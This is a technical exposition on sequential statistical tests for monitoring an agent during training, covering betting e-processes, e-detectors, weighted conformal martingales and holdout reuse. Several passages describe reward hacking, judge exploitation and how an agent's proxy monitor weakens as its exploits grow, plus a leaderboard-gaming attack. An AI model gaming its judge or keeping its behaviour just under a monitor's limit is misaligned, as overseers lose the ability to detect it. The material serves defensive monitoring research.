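Suppose every judge score lies between 0 and 1, and the team wants to test the null hypothesis that the expected score never exceeds a limit m. At every step t, the null requires

E[xₜ | everything before step t] ≤ m.

The left side is the conditional mean of the score. Each update to the agent may change this mean, as long as it stays at or below m.

The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each score arrives it chooses a stake λₜ, and its wealth then becomes

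Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(xₜ − m)).

With m = 0.6 and a stake of 1, a score of 0.7 multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.9. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/m, so that even a score of zero can't make the wealth negative. It must also be predictable, meaning that the team fixes it before seeing the current score, but it may depend in any way on earlier scores, earlier outputs or the agent's parameters. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this bet for bounded data in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, without assuming independence.

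The proof that the team can't expect to profit under the null takes one line. The past determines both Wₜ₋₁ and λₜ, so only xₜ is still random:

E[Wₜ | past] = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(E[xₜ | past] − m)) ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

The inequality holds because the stake is never negative and the conditional mean is at most m. Expected wealth therefore never rises, so it stays at or below its starting value of 1. This is true even if the scores are dependent or have different distributions, and no matter how the agent uses the past. Such a wealth process is a test supermartingale.

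Ville's inequality turns this fact into a test. Under the null,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the team stops betting when its wealth first reaches 1/α, by setting every later stake to zero. The rules allow this, so expected wealth is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that wealth has reached 1/α by step t. Expected wealth is at least p · (1/α), because wealth is never negative. So p is at most α for every t, and the same bound holds over an endless run. A team that rejects the null when its wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every score.

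### When the agent reacts to the wealth

Suppose the limit is 0.6, the stake is 1, and the agent's first score is 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. The agent's training code can read the team's wealth. If the wealth rose, the agent switches to risky outputs, which score 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the wealth fell, it switches to outputs that always score 0.6.

| First score | Wealth | Second score | Final wealth | Probability |
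|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.54 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The two scores are dependent because the first determines how widely the second can vary, but expected final wealth is still 0.3 × 1.54 + 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1. The team may also react to the first score. If it raises its stake to 1.5 after a first score of 0.7, final wealth in the first two outcomes becomes 1.76 and 0.11, and the expectation is still 1. The agent can raise expected wealth above 1 only by pushing a conditional mean above 0.6, which would make the null false.

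Tests that rely on a normal approximation don't have this protection. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) gives an example with two options whose rewards have the same mean. The experimenter chooses between them at random for a few rounds, then picks the option with the better average 90% of the time. To estimate the first option's mean, the experimenter divides each of its rewards by the probability of having chosen it. If rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the variance of each later term is about 1.1 when the first option won the early rounds and 10 when it lost. Luck in the early rounds determines which variance applies, so the estimate follows a mixture of two normal distributions however long the experiment runs. An ordinary average of the option's rewards stays approximately normal here, but not if the random phase takes up half of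 the experiment. An agent that shifts towards outputs with lucky early scores adapts in much the same way.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

The wealth process is an e-process, which is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution the null allows. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. Some nulls are so broad that no single bet can build wealth against them. For these, Ramdas and colleagues describe playing a separate game against each part of the null and counting only the smallest wealth. This minimum is an e-process, though it may not be a supermartingale, and it can still grow when the null is false. Exchangeability is one such broad null, and conformal martingales offer another way to test it.

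Several recent methods for AI systems use e-processes because people choose what to test as results come in. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor pick new test cases based on earlier failures. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) multiplies successive gains to decide which model settings meet a risk limit, because ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the data determine when to stop. A team that prefers p-values can report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains is a valid p-value at any time. If the wealth peaked at 25 and has since fallen to 3, the p-value is 0.04.

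Betting can also estimate a mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run one game for every candidate value of m and allow negative stakes, so the team can also bet on low scores. They discard a candidate when the wealth in its game reaches 1/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − α. This version requires the conditional mean to be the same at every step, which is unlikely for an agent in training.

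*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives intervals for the running average of each score's expected value given the past, which may change at every step. The team predicts each score from the earlier ones and adds up the squared errors. Poor predictions widen the intervals but don't invalidate them. If the errors have a typical size of 0.2, the explicit 95% formula gives a margin of about ±0.020 after 3,200 scores, compared with ±0.007 for an ordinary interval with a single planned look. After 64,000 scores, the margins are ±0.0036 and ±0.0015. Tighter versions in the same paper need numerical computation and can keep the width within about twice that of the ordinary interval.

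### Restarting the bet at every possible change time

A single bet is a poor change detector because it can lose nearly everything before the change. Suppose the limit is 0.6, the stake is 1.5 and the agent scores 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.229 per score. If after 100 scores the agent starts to score 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.105 per score, and the wealth takes about 219 more scores to return to its starting value of 1.

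The e-detector of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solves this by starting a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step. It adds up the wealth of all the bets:

Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0 and Lₙ = 1 + λₙ(xₙ − m).

The 1 inside the brackets is the new bet. The scores in the earlier CUSUM example were 0.70, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.80. With a limit of 0.6 and a stake of 1.5, the factors are 1.15, 0.925, 1.45 and 1.30, so M goes from 0 to 1.15, 1.99, 4.33 and 6.93. The detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only the largest bet. If the factor is a likelihood ratio, this version is ordinary CUSUM on a different scale. The sum always reaches a given threshold no later than the largest bet does.

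A simple accounting argument gives the average run length. Let N be the time of the alarm. The team puts in one new unit at each step until then, so it has put in N units in total. Whether it places the unit for step j depends only on whether an alarm came in the first j − 1 steps, so the past settles that question before score j arrives. From then on, the unit is an ordinary bet against the null, and its expected value at the alarm is at most 1. Adding up the units gives E[M_N] ≤ E[N]. But M is at least 1/α when the alarm occurs, and therefore

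E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ 1/α.

If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, E[N] is infinite and the bound still holds. A threshold of 10,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 without requiring independent scores, a known distribution or a simulation of unchanged data. The proof needs only factors that are never negative and have a conditional mean of at most 1. The guarantee also holds if earlier scores determine when the change happens and what the new distribution is.

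The added delay can be modest. In the example where the agent moves to scoring 0.5 or 0.9, the first-order delay at a threshold of 10,000 is 9.21/0.1045, or about 88 scores. Classical CUSUM had a delay of 74 in the example with the same shift and spread, but it relied on knowing both distributions exactly. Shin and colleagues' upper bound for this case is about 96 scores. Unlike the guarantee on average run length, their delay bounds assume that scores after the change are independent of those before it and follow a stable distribution. An agent that keeps learning violates both assumptions, so the team knows how often to expect false alarms but not how long detection will take.

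Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018, which were neither independent nor identically distributed. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. This shows that the method can work without a model of the data, but one well-known change is a weak test of how quickly it detects changes.

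To limit the probability of any false alarm in a run, a team can give the new bets starting amounts that add up to at most 1, instead of one unit each. Later bets then start with less, so the detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time of the change.

### Which hypothesis suits a learning agent?

A valid test is useful only if its null hypothesis stays true during ordinary learning. The hypothesis that nothing has changed does not, because the first effective update makes it false.

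A limit on every conditional mean lets the agent keep changing within bounds the team chooses. For example, the team might score each output 1 if it contains a known trick and 0 otherwise, and test whether the trick's rate ever exceeds 1%. If the rate rises to 3%, a stake of about 2 brings the wealth from 1 to 20 in about 230 outputs, which is fewer than four batches of 64. A floor under the judge score works the same way with the factor 1 + λ(m − x), and detects a collapse in training. A ceiling on the judge score is less useful because a successful agent will exceed it, unless the team can set it at a level that honest answers can't exceed.

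*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) tests the running average of a deployed model's loss instead. The test is meant to ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when the average loss since deployment exceeds the original loss by more than a set tolerance. A separate labelled sample gives an upper bound on the original loss, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the running average. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

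Tests of the running average do not use the betting construction when the mean varies, because high means can make a bet profitable even if earlier low means keep the average below the limit. Suppose the mean score is 0.5 for 1,000 scores and then rises to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.6. The running average doesn't reach 0.6 until score 2,000. Howard and colleagues' explicit 95% formula gives an alarm at about score 2,650, or 1,650 scores after the rise. An e-detector for the conditional mean, with a threshold of 10,000, gives one about 88 scores after the rise. The two methods control false alarms differently, but most of the difference in delay comes from the hypotheses they test. Testing the running average is suited to limiting total harm over a deployment, while testing every conditional mean against the limit is better for detecting that an agent has recently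 gone wrong.

Under the conditional-mean null, each score's expected value given the past scores is at most the limit. Correlated scores can violate this null even when their long-run average never exceeds the limit. For example, if scores average 0.6 and neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected score after a 0.8 may be 0.7. A test that bets only after high scores can then reject a limit of 0.6. The rejection is statistically valid because some conditional means are above the limit, but the team may not have wanted to detect this.

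Training systems that sample several outputs for each prompt create this kind of correlation, because the outputs for an easy prompt all tend to score high. If the system draws its prompts at random, the team can bet on the average score for each prompt instead of on each output. With eight outputs per prompt and the same stake of 1.5, this raises the first-order delay in the e-detector example from 88 outputs to at least 530.

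### Monitoring a model that changes itself

Test-time adaptation is a real case of a model that changes while someone monitors it. A deployed classifier updates its parameters on each batch of unlabelled inputs to cope with changes such as noisier images. This often helps, but sometimes the classifier collapses and assigns every image to the same class.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the running-average test to such models. It defines the risk at step k as the current model's expected loss on the current data, given all earlier inputs, since those inputs determined the model. The null hypothesis is that the average of these risks never exceeds the original model's risk by more than a tolerance. With labelled data, a confidence sequence can test this as before.

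But labels are usually unavailable during adaptation, so Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as a proxy. They flag an input when the uncertainty is above a threshold. For classification errors, their lower bound is

running error rate ≥ share of inputs flagged − share flagged wrongly in the original data.

If the model flags 30% of the new inputs, and on labelled original data it flagged 8% of inputs it classified correctly, the bound is 22%. The bound holds if, on average, the share of wrongly flagged inputs has not risen by more than the share of errors that go unflagged. Adaptation changes how uncertain a model tends to be, so the threshold is recomputed for each new version on 1,000 labelled examples.

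In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the monitor raised no alarm on unchanged images and raised one within 25 steps on severely corrupted images, for every adaptation method tested. When they caused a collapse by setting the learning rate very high, the monitor soon detected it. A simpler monitor that used uncertainty directly as the loss raised a false alarm with one method on unchanged images and missed a real increase in errors on a set of yearbook portraits. With methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, however, uncertainty was a poor proxy, and the main monitor failed to detect severe shifts until they replaced uncertainty with a measure of distance. They also note that a team can't check the condition on wrong flags without labels.

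Suppose the proxy in the same bound is a judge that flags 15% of an agent's outputs as bad, and 5% of all outputs are good ones that it flags wrongly. The lower bound on the rate of bad outputs is then 10%. If exploits that the judge accepts grow to 80% of outputs, the judge flags only 3% and the bound falls below zero. The bound is still correct, and the monitor's false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor becomes less likely to raise an alarm as the agent gets worse. In the collapse experiment, the proxy still reflected the model's errors, but an agent that trains against its judge learns to produce the errors that the judge misses.

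### What still breaks the guarantee

Betting tests allow almost any dependence between scores, but a few common practices invalidate them.

Many reward models produce unbounded scores. With a ceiling of 0.6 on the mean and a stake of 1, a score of −4 multiplies the wealth by −3.6. Negative wealth invalidates the proof of Ville's inequality, which assumes that cases without an alarm never contribute a negative amount. Testing a ceiling on the mean requires a lower bound on the scores, and testing a floor requires an upper bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that no amount of data can bound the mean of unbounded scores without further assumptions, because very rare, very large values could dominate it. The team can clip scores to a fixed range, but the test then concerns the mean of the clipped scores.

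If the stake depends on the current score, wealth can easily grow even when the null is true. Suppose the scores are 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, so the null that the mean is at most 0.6 is true. A team that stakes 1.5 on every 0.7 and nothing on every 0.5 never loses, and its wealth reaches 20 after about 43 scores. Choosing the stake from the variance of the batch it applies to is a milder form of the same mistake, as is rescaling the scores by the mean and spread of their own batch, which GRPO does for its weights.

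Unrecorded selection has a similar effect. If a logging system keeps only the better of every two outputs, the recorded scores in this example average 0.65, and a constant stake of 1.5 brings the wealth to 20 after about 47 of them. Selection does no harm if it depends only on past data, as when the team logs more outputs after a suspicious batch. If the current output affects its own chance of selection, the team has to record that probability and correct for it.

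Estimating the baseline can also cause false alarms. Suppose a team sets the limit to the average of the first 500 scores and tests whether later scores exceed it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this average has a standard error of about 0.009. If it happens to be 0.009 too low, an unchanged agent's mean will always be above the limit, and a well-chosen small stake will bring the wealth to 20 after roughly 3,000 scores. This would be a valid test of whether the agent's mean exceeds the limit, but not of whether it has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead set the limit to an upper confidence bound from a separate sample. For 1,000 independent scores and an error probability of 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.043, so the test can't detect rises smaller than that.

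### Power and meaning

Validity limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. A test that always stakes zero is valid but never raises an alarm. Stakes that are too large can also miss a shift. If the scores are 0.42 or 0.82 with equal probability, their mean of 0.62 is above the limit of 0.6, yet a constant stake of 1.5 shrinks the team's wealth in the long run. A stake of 0.5 raises it to 20 after about 600 scores. Since the team rarely knows the size of the shift, it can estimate a good stake from earlier scores or divide its wealth among several stakes, as Shin and colleagues do by averaging several e-detectors.

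The agent can't raise the false-alarm probability above α, but it can affect power. If it keeps every conditional mean just below the limit, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. For example, if an exploiting agent has settled at independent scores with a mean of 0.84, the team can't detect the exploitation by testing against a limit of 0.85, because the null is true.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, because exploitation and real improvement can produce the same judge scores, as in the two-behaviour model. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a similar warning about a test that certifies a language model's dominant answer to a question. The test samples repeated responses and may use a reward model's scores to choose the bets, and its certificate stays valid even if the reward model is bad. But the certificate shows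 only that the answer dominates under the language model's own distribution, so a confidently wrong language model soon gets a certificate for its wrong answer. To draw conclusions about quality, a team has to bet on measurements of quality. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does this with human labels and the same rule of starting with a wealth of 1 and rejecting when it reaches 1/α.

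## Can tests that need exchangeable data be repaired by reweighting?

Betting against a mean requires the team to choose a limit, such as 0.6, but conformal test martingales don't. They bet against exchangeability, the hypothesis that the observations have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it, even if that distribution is unknown. An agent violates it at the first update that changes its outputs. Likelihood-ratio weights can correct for the violation because the team knows how each update changed the policy, but the correction needs more reference data as the policy moves further.

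### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale ranks each new observation among the earlier ones. Suppose the earlier judge scores are 0.70, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.80, and the new score is 0.85. One of the five scores is higher than the new one, so the p-value is

p = (1 + u)/5,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, and u spreads each rank evenly over a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. The p-value is therefore uniform, whatever the distribution of the scores. It is also independent of the earlier p-values.

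*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as gambling against this uniform distribution. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε fixed in advance. If the team sets ε to −1, wealth grows when p-values are small, which happens when scores are unusually high. Under exchangeability, p averages 0.5, so expected wealth stays at 1 and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

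The stake may depend on earlier p-values but not on the raw scores. A shuffled pack of cards is exchangeable, yet anyone who has seen the first 51 cards knows the last one and can bet on its rank with certainty. The earlier ranks alone don't reveal the last card's rank. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the general result that, under exchangeability, any martingale that uses the full data must stay constant and therefore has no power.

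### Why harmless learning causes an alarm

The p-value is uniform only if every rank is equally likely. After an update, the new output comes from a different policy, so swapping it with an earlier output changes the probability of the whole sequence.

Suppose useful learning raises the mean score from 0.60 to 0.70, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 0.2. A new score then exceeds a randomly chosen earlier score 64% of the time, and the p-values average 0.36. With ε = −1 and a long record of earlier scores, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.095 per score, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 31 scores, about half a batch of 64. The alarm is correct, but like the earlier detectors' alarms, it shows only that the agent is learning.

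The test also loses sensitivity over time, because new scores join the pool that later scores are ranked against. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids it but makes the p-values dependent, since they share reference scores. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for this dependence by computing the exact distribution of each rank given the earlier ranks. This restores the false-alarm guarantee, but learning still causes an alarm.

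### Weights that account for the update

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction for cases where the inputs change but the distribution of the label given the input does not. For an agent, the input is a prompt with its output, and the label is the judge score. Each reference item i gets a weight proportional to

π_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ),

the probability of its output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The new item gets a weight by the same formula, and all the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The p-value is then the total weight of the reference items that score higher than the new one, plus u times the new item's own weight.

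To see why this works, suppose we have the reference items and the new item but don't know which one is new. If it is item i, the probability of the data is the product of all the items' reference probabilities times item i's ratio. The product is the same for every i, so only the ratio affects which item is likely to be new. If all the ratios are equal, every item is equally likely to be new, and we get the ordinary conformal p-value.

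Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended the method to what they call feedback covariate shift, where the distribution of the new input depends on the reference data. This happens, for example, when a scientist trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to design a new one. The weight for each reference protein must then be computed with the model that would have resulted if that protein and the new one had been swapped. This means training a model for every reference item, which is impractical for a large agent. Their alternative is to split the data and calibrate only on items not used in training. A team can do the same by keeping its reference outputs out of the agent's updates.

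Data splitting handles one comparison between a reference set and a later policy, but in a long training run each output can depend on everything before it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that correct weights exist even then. However, the general formula sums over every possible order of the data, and twenty items have more than two billion billion orders.

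### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) turned weighted p-values into a monitoring system. Its null hypothesis is that the distribution of the label given the input is unchanged and that the weights correctly describe any change in the inputs. The system starts with an ordinary conformal martingale and runs a second one on the inputs alone. When the second detects a shift, WATCH begins estimating weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

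If the weights can correct for the new inputs, the main martingale raises no alarm. An alarm from the main martingale alone points to concept shift, a change in the labels for given inputs. If both martingales raise alarms, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct.

The test on medical spending records included a harmless shift towards younger, better-educated patients after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm threshold and the weighted one did not. On slightly corrupted images, weighting cut the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 for handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 for photographs. On the most severely corrupted photographs, the weighted version raised an alarm after an average of 130 images, and the ordinary one after 170.

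The weighted and ordinary martingales detected concept shifts in three tabular datasets about equally fast, with average delays of 115 to 192 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks a model's risk, took 475 to 813 cases. Part of the gap is probably because a conformal martingale responds to any change in the pattern of errors, not only to a higher loss. The shifts were simulated and did not depend on the model's behaviour, so the experiments provide little evidence about monitoring a system that reacts to its own scores.

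The theory is also weaker for such systems. Early versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, but a later revision gives a counterexample with three binary observations. The third depends on the order of the first two, and a bettor who exploits this gains 8.3% on average in a round where the null is true. The corrected theorem allows each observation to depend on the earlier values but not on their order. Learners usually violate the order condition, because training on the same two batches in a different order produces a different policy.

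Under WATCH's own null hypothesis the observations are independent, so the condition holds. But the software reuses one fixed calibration set, so its guarantee is only approximate unless that set is very large. Prinster and colleagues note that drawing new calibration data for every test point would remove this problem. It would also suit a learning agent. Given the past, the current policy is fixed, and reference items that no earlier test or update has used are independent of it, so each weighted p-value is uniform whatever happened before. With 100 reference items per test, 100,000 stored outputs would be enough for 1,000 tests.

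### Known weights and what they reveal

Most applications have to estimate the weights, and a poor estimate can itself cause an alarm. In one WATCH simulation, weights from logistic regression led to an alarm on a harmless shift, while weights from a neural network did not. A language-model agent avoids this problem because it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents in general. The probability that each policy takes an action is known, even though the world's response to that action is not.

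The probabilities must come from the policy that wrote the output. *PipelineRL* (2025) warns that this policy often differs from the one in training because it has older parameters, stores numbers at lower precision or runs on different software. A team should therefore record the probabilities when the agent generates each output.

With correct weights, the test responds to a change in the judge or the prompts but not to learning. It also doesn't respond to exploitation, because a fixed judge still gives each output the same score. In the two-behaviour model with a penalty, where the exploiting share rises from 1% to 80%, reweighting the original scores predicts a mean of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The judge's actual scores have the same mean, so the test has no change to detect.

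Reweighting can reveal exploitation if people have labelled the reference outputs. Applying the same weights to true quality instead of judge scores gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, without any new labels. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a way to check such estimates by comparing the reweighted reference labels with those of a small sample of current items.

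### How much reference data is left?

Uneven weights make a reference set less informative. Let w be the ratio of new to old probability, which averages 1 over the reference policy. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, n/E[w²], which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to study training on outputs from an outdated policy. When the share of one behaviour goes from p to q and nothing else changes,

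E[w²] = q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p).

If exploits rise from 1% to 80% of outputs, each exploit in the reference set gets a weight of 80 and each honest output a weight of about 0.2. E[w²] is then 64, so 1,000 reference items have an effective sample size of about 16. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, reweighting raises the standard error of their mean from 0.006 to 0.05.

| Exploiting share now (1% in the reference data) | Effective size of 1,000 items |
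|---|---|
| 2% | 990 |
| 10% | 550 |
| 20% | 215 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 80% | 16 |

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that whatever occurs now must have had a positive probability in the reference data. Otherwise, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Language models give almost every output some probability, but the test can still fail when that probability is tiny. If an exploit had a probability of one in a million and now makes up 80% of outputs, 1,000 reference items will almost certainly contain no instances of it. A new instance then holds over 99.9% of the total weight, so its p-value is approximately the random number u and the test has no power.

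When the new item's own weight is too large, WATCH handles this case by setting u to zero, which makes the p-values tiny and soon triggers an alarm. The alarm means that the reference data no longer cover what the agent does, whether the new behaviour is good or bad. Fannjiang and colleagues saw the same limit when they designed proteins for virus shells. Their intervals for a protein's measured quality had close to the intended 90% coverage, but at the strongest level of optimisation, more than 17% of the designed proteins got infinitely wide intervals.

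### Long outputs

The figure of 16 applies when training changes only how often each behaviour occurs. Real updates also change the wording, and an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each token then multiplies E[w²] by 1.01, and a set of 1,000 outputs has an effective size of about 370 if each output is 100 tokens long, 7 at 500 tokens, and less than 1 at 1,000 tokens.

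Effective sample size can be too pessimistic, because a few enormous but rare weights can dominate E[w²]. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) confirms that e^D never exceeds E[w²] and can be far smaller. In the same example, D is about 0.005 per token, so outputs of 1,000 tokens need only about 145 reference items, but outputs of 3,000 tokens need about 3 million.

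Some training methods reduce the variance by averaging the token ratios over the length of the output. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this average is biased, so it can't replace the exact weight in a conformal test. A team could instead sort outputs into behaviours and weight each output by the change in its behaviour's share, which avoids the length problem. This assumes that outputs within each behaviour have stayed the same, and that someone has already identified the exploit.

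Another option is to limit how far the policy moves. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues cap the probability ratio and enforce the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's outputs. If no output becomes more than β times as likely, E[w²] is at most β, so with a cap of 5, 1,000 reference items have an effective sample size of at least 200. Like the penalty in the two-behaviour model, the cap also limits useful learning, since a behaviour that started at 1% could not rise above 5%.

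Reweighting is therefore practical for short outputs, such as labels or brief answers, and for a reference policy only a few updates old. In the penalised model, the exploiting share rises from 64% at time 40 to 75% at time 60, and 1,000 reference items from time 40, reweighted to match time 60, have an effective sample size of 950. But a recent reference set can't reveal a judge change that happened before the team collected it. For long chains of reasoning, or for an agent that has moved far from its starting point, the weights are too uneven to be useful, so the team needs fresh measurements of current outputs.

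## How long can a fixed evaluation set be reused while the learner adapts to it?

Human labels are expensive, so a team will want to reuse the same labelled items many times during a run. Suppose its evaluation set has n tasks with human-verified answers. At each check, the current agent attempts every task and the team records the share it gets right. If the team then uses this share to choose the better of two checkpoints, change a training setting or adjust the judge, the next agent depends on those n tasks.

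Adaptive data analysis studies this situation, where each question about a dataset depends on earlier answers. A question is a function that assigns each item a number between 0 and 1, such as whether a particular agent solves a task. The correct answer is the function's average over the population the items came from. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) asked how many such questions an analyst can answer accurately using n items.

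### How selection inflates a score

Suppose 100 checkpoints would each solve 60% of the tasks in the population, and their results are independent. On 1,000 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.55 percentage points. The highest of 100 normal values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint scores about 64%. With 10,000 checkpoints, the best scores about 66%. Selection alone causes this inflation, since all the checkpoints are equally good and none used the evaluation set in training.

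Using the scores to build the next candidate does far more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that score yes/no answers. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above one half and combines them by majority vote. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates a version that also uses the low-scoring sheets, with every answer reversed. With 1,000 questions, the combined sheet's score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions, although it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

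A short calculation gives almost the same figure. A random sheet, reversed if necessary, scores above one half by 0.4/√n on average. After k sheets, the majority answer to any one question is right with probability about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = n this is 0.79. The attack requires no understanding of the questions, because it only reinforces random variations that happen to score above average. GRPO does roughly the same with an agent's outputs.

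### Three rates of error

For k questions fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that any of the n-item averages is wrong by more than ε:

P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The error therefore grows only with the square root of log k. If each question may depend on earlier answers, plain averages can be wrong by about √(k/n). *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that this error is no better in the worst case than the error from splitting the data into k parts and using each part once. Adding calibrated noise to every answer reduces the error to about k^(1/4)/√n.

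| Questions and answers | Error, up to constants | Error for n = k = 10,000 | Items needed for an error of 0.05 with k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | √(log k / n) | 0.025 | 2,600 |
| Adaptive, plain averages | √(k/n) | 1 (no information) | 4,000,000 |
| Adaptive, calibrated noise | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.1 | 40,000 |

The figures for fixed questions come from Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% failure probability. The adaptive figures use constants of 1 and leave out logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not for choosing a sample size. The calibrated-noise analysis includes a factor of √(log k), which alone would raise 0.1 to about 0.3.

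### Why adding noise protects the sample

The noise rate comes from differential privacy, a framework developed for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one item in the dataset multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε.

Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy also prevents overfitting. Let φ be the question a learner asks after seeing private answers about a dataset, and let x be one item in that dataset. Suppose x were replaced with a fresh item before the learner starts. The learner would then choose φ without any information about x, so φ(x) would average to the population mean of φ. Privacy ensures that the replacement barely changes the probability of choosing any given question, so in the original dataset φ(x) must average within e^ε − 1 of the population mean.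 This holds for every item, and therefore for the average over the whole dataset. It also holds however the learner uses the answers, because any computation on private answers is itself private.

The right amount of noise balances the error it adds against the error from overfitting. Changing one of n items moves an average by at most 1/n, so noise of typical size σ limits the privacy loss from one answer to about 1/(σn). Over k answers, the loss grows to about √k/(σn), because individual losses partly cancel. The noise adds an error of about σ, and overfitting adds about √k/(σn). These are equal when σ = k^(1/4)/√n. For n = k = 10,000, that means noise of typical size 0.1 in every answer.

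The first analysis, by Dwork and colleagues, gave a somewhat worse rate, which *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the current rate as about √k/α² items for an error of α, ignoring logarithmic factors.

At this rate the error reaches 1 when k is about n², and no practical method can do much better in general. Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions. Slower algorithms can answer exponentially many, but their running time grows with the number of possible data items, which for text is far too large for these algorithms to be practical. The proof assumes an adversary who knows the true distribution and chooses the worst possible questions. It therefore limits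 what a method can guarantee against every learner, but doesn't show that an ordinary training run would overfit this much.

### Thresholdout

Noise is wasteful when most checks only confirm what the team already knows. Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reveals new information only when a result on the training data fails to carry over. It has access to a training set, a hidden holdout set and a budget B. For each question, it takes these steps:

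1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average.
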